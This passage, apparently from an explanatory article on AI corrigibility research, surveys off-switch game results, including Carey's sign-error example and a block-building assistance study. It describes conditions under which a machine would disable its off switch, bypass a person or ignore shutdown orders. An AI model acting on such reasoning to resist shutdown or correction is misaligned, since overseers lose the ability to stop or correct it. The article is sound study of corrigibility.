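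In the right-hand column, the person errs often enough that acting at once is worth slightly more than deferring, so the machine no longer has a reason to defer. This happens whenever the person errs more than 2 times in 11. In the left-hand column, the person could err up to 3 times in 7 before the machine would do better by switching itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse for the machine than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. A machine that is certain what the person wants does worse by deferring to anyone who might make a mistake. As an example of when a machine should sometimes not defer, they describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

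Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. More uncertainty makes the machine more willing to defer but less able to choose a helpful action, and this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The theorem also assumes that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what the person wants. If the machine had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

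Later researchers gave the person more realistic limits. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a boundedly rational person who reveals a taste in risotto by comparing recipes with different amounts of butter. The person chooses almost at random between recipes of nearly equal quality, and much more reliably when one is far better. Even with such a person, Benavoli and colleagues find that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But most errors in their model occur in choices that hardly matter, while real people also make serious mistakes in important decisions, especially when they do not understand the system.

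### When the machine knows more than the person

The original game assumes that the person knows whether the action is good, but the machine may know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that has code for deleting files. The code works on only one of two operating systems, an old one or a new one. Only the person knows which system the computer has, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

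| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer has the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best rule is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs code for the old system without asking, since that code can do little damage, and asks only about code for the new one. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So a machine can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person whose interests it shares.

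In this example, the assistant could always defer if it told the person which kind of code it had. The person could then allow only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the machine can communicate everything it has observed. But an advanced AI system may have far more information than it could explain or than a person could take in. Garber and colleagues also show that limited communication can make the machine defer less often. Giving the person more information can have the same effect.

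### When the machine's model of people is wrong

The game also assumes that the machine's model of what people want is correct. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a machine might not defer even if it is uncertain, because it may not value learning or may not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example of the harm a single programming error can do. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one, which is worth 2 for half of all users and −50 for the other half. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, in which case the machine calculates that the risky action is worth +54 to the second group. A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever probability it assigns to each group, and it ignores an order to shut down because nothing the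 user says could change its choice. In 5 percent of cases the machine is faulty and the user is in the second group, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is more than the machine can ever gain.

The error can be an omitted goal as well as a reversed sign. A machine that learns by updating probabilities gives any goal its designers left out a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Designers who cannot list everything people want will probably not list every possible version of what people want either. The machine may therefore be uncertain which of several goals is right but confident that one of them is.

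Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on much less, such as one small, verified part of the program. In his example, if the machine always obeys a shutdown order, the user can ask for the safe action and switch the machine off if it disobeys. The average value is then 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the situation in which the user can give that order, the disaster returns. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also aims for a guarantee that does not depend on learning everything people want. It specifies a small set of goals and proves that they are enough to make a machine accept correction in a version of Garber's game.

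Researchers have also tried to make learning machines practical. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a program that helps a Minecraft player without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible building goals the player has. Such a program still needs a model of how the player behaves.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much depends on that model, using a robot that helps a person build either a square or an L from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The square needs two more at the side, while the L needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

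Suppose the person wants the square, but the robot starts with only a 20 percent belief in it. The robot assumes that people choose their moves as if they were working alone. Someone building a square would then have to place a block at the side, while someone building an L could start with either block and would choose the side half of the time. If the person places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the square becomes:

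(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still thinks the L is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the goal is an L and puts the last block at the side. The robot builds an L either way, and the person cannot stop it. This happens whenever the robot initially assigns the square a probability below one third.

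Lazarski and Fernández Fisac correct this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted an L would place a block on top, because that leaves no doubt. The robot therefore infers that someone who places a block at the side wants a square, and it builds one whatever it believed at first. They prove that this works in a limited class of tasks, in which people can signal every goal clearly without losing anything.

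Their robot responds better to people who signal in this way, but not everyone will signal. Someone who wants an L and isn't thinking about the robot may place the side block first, and the robot will then build a square.
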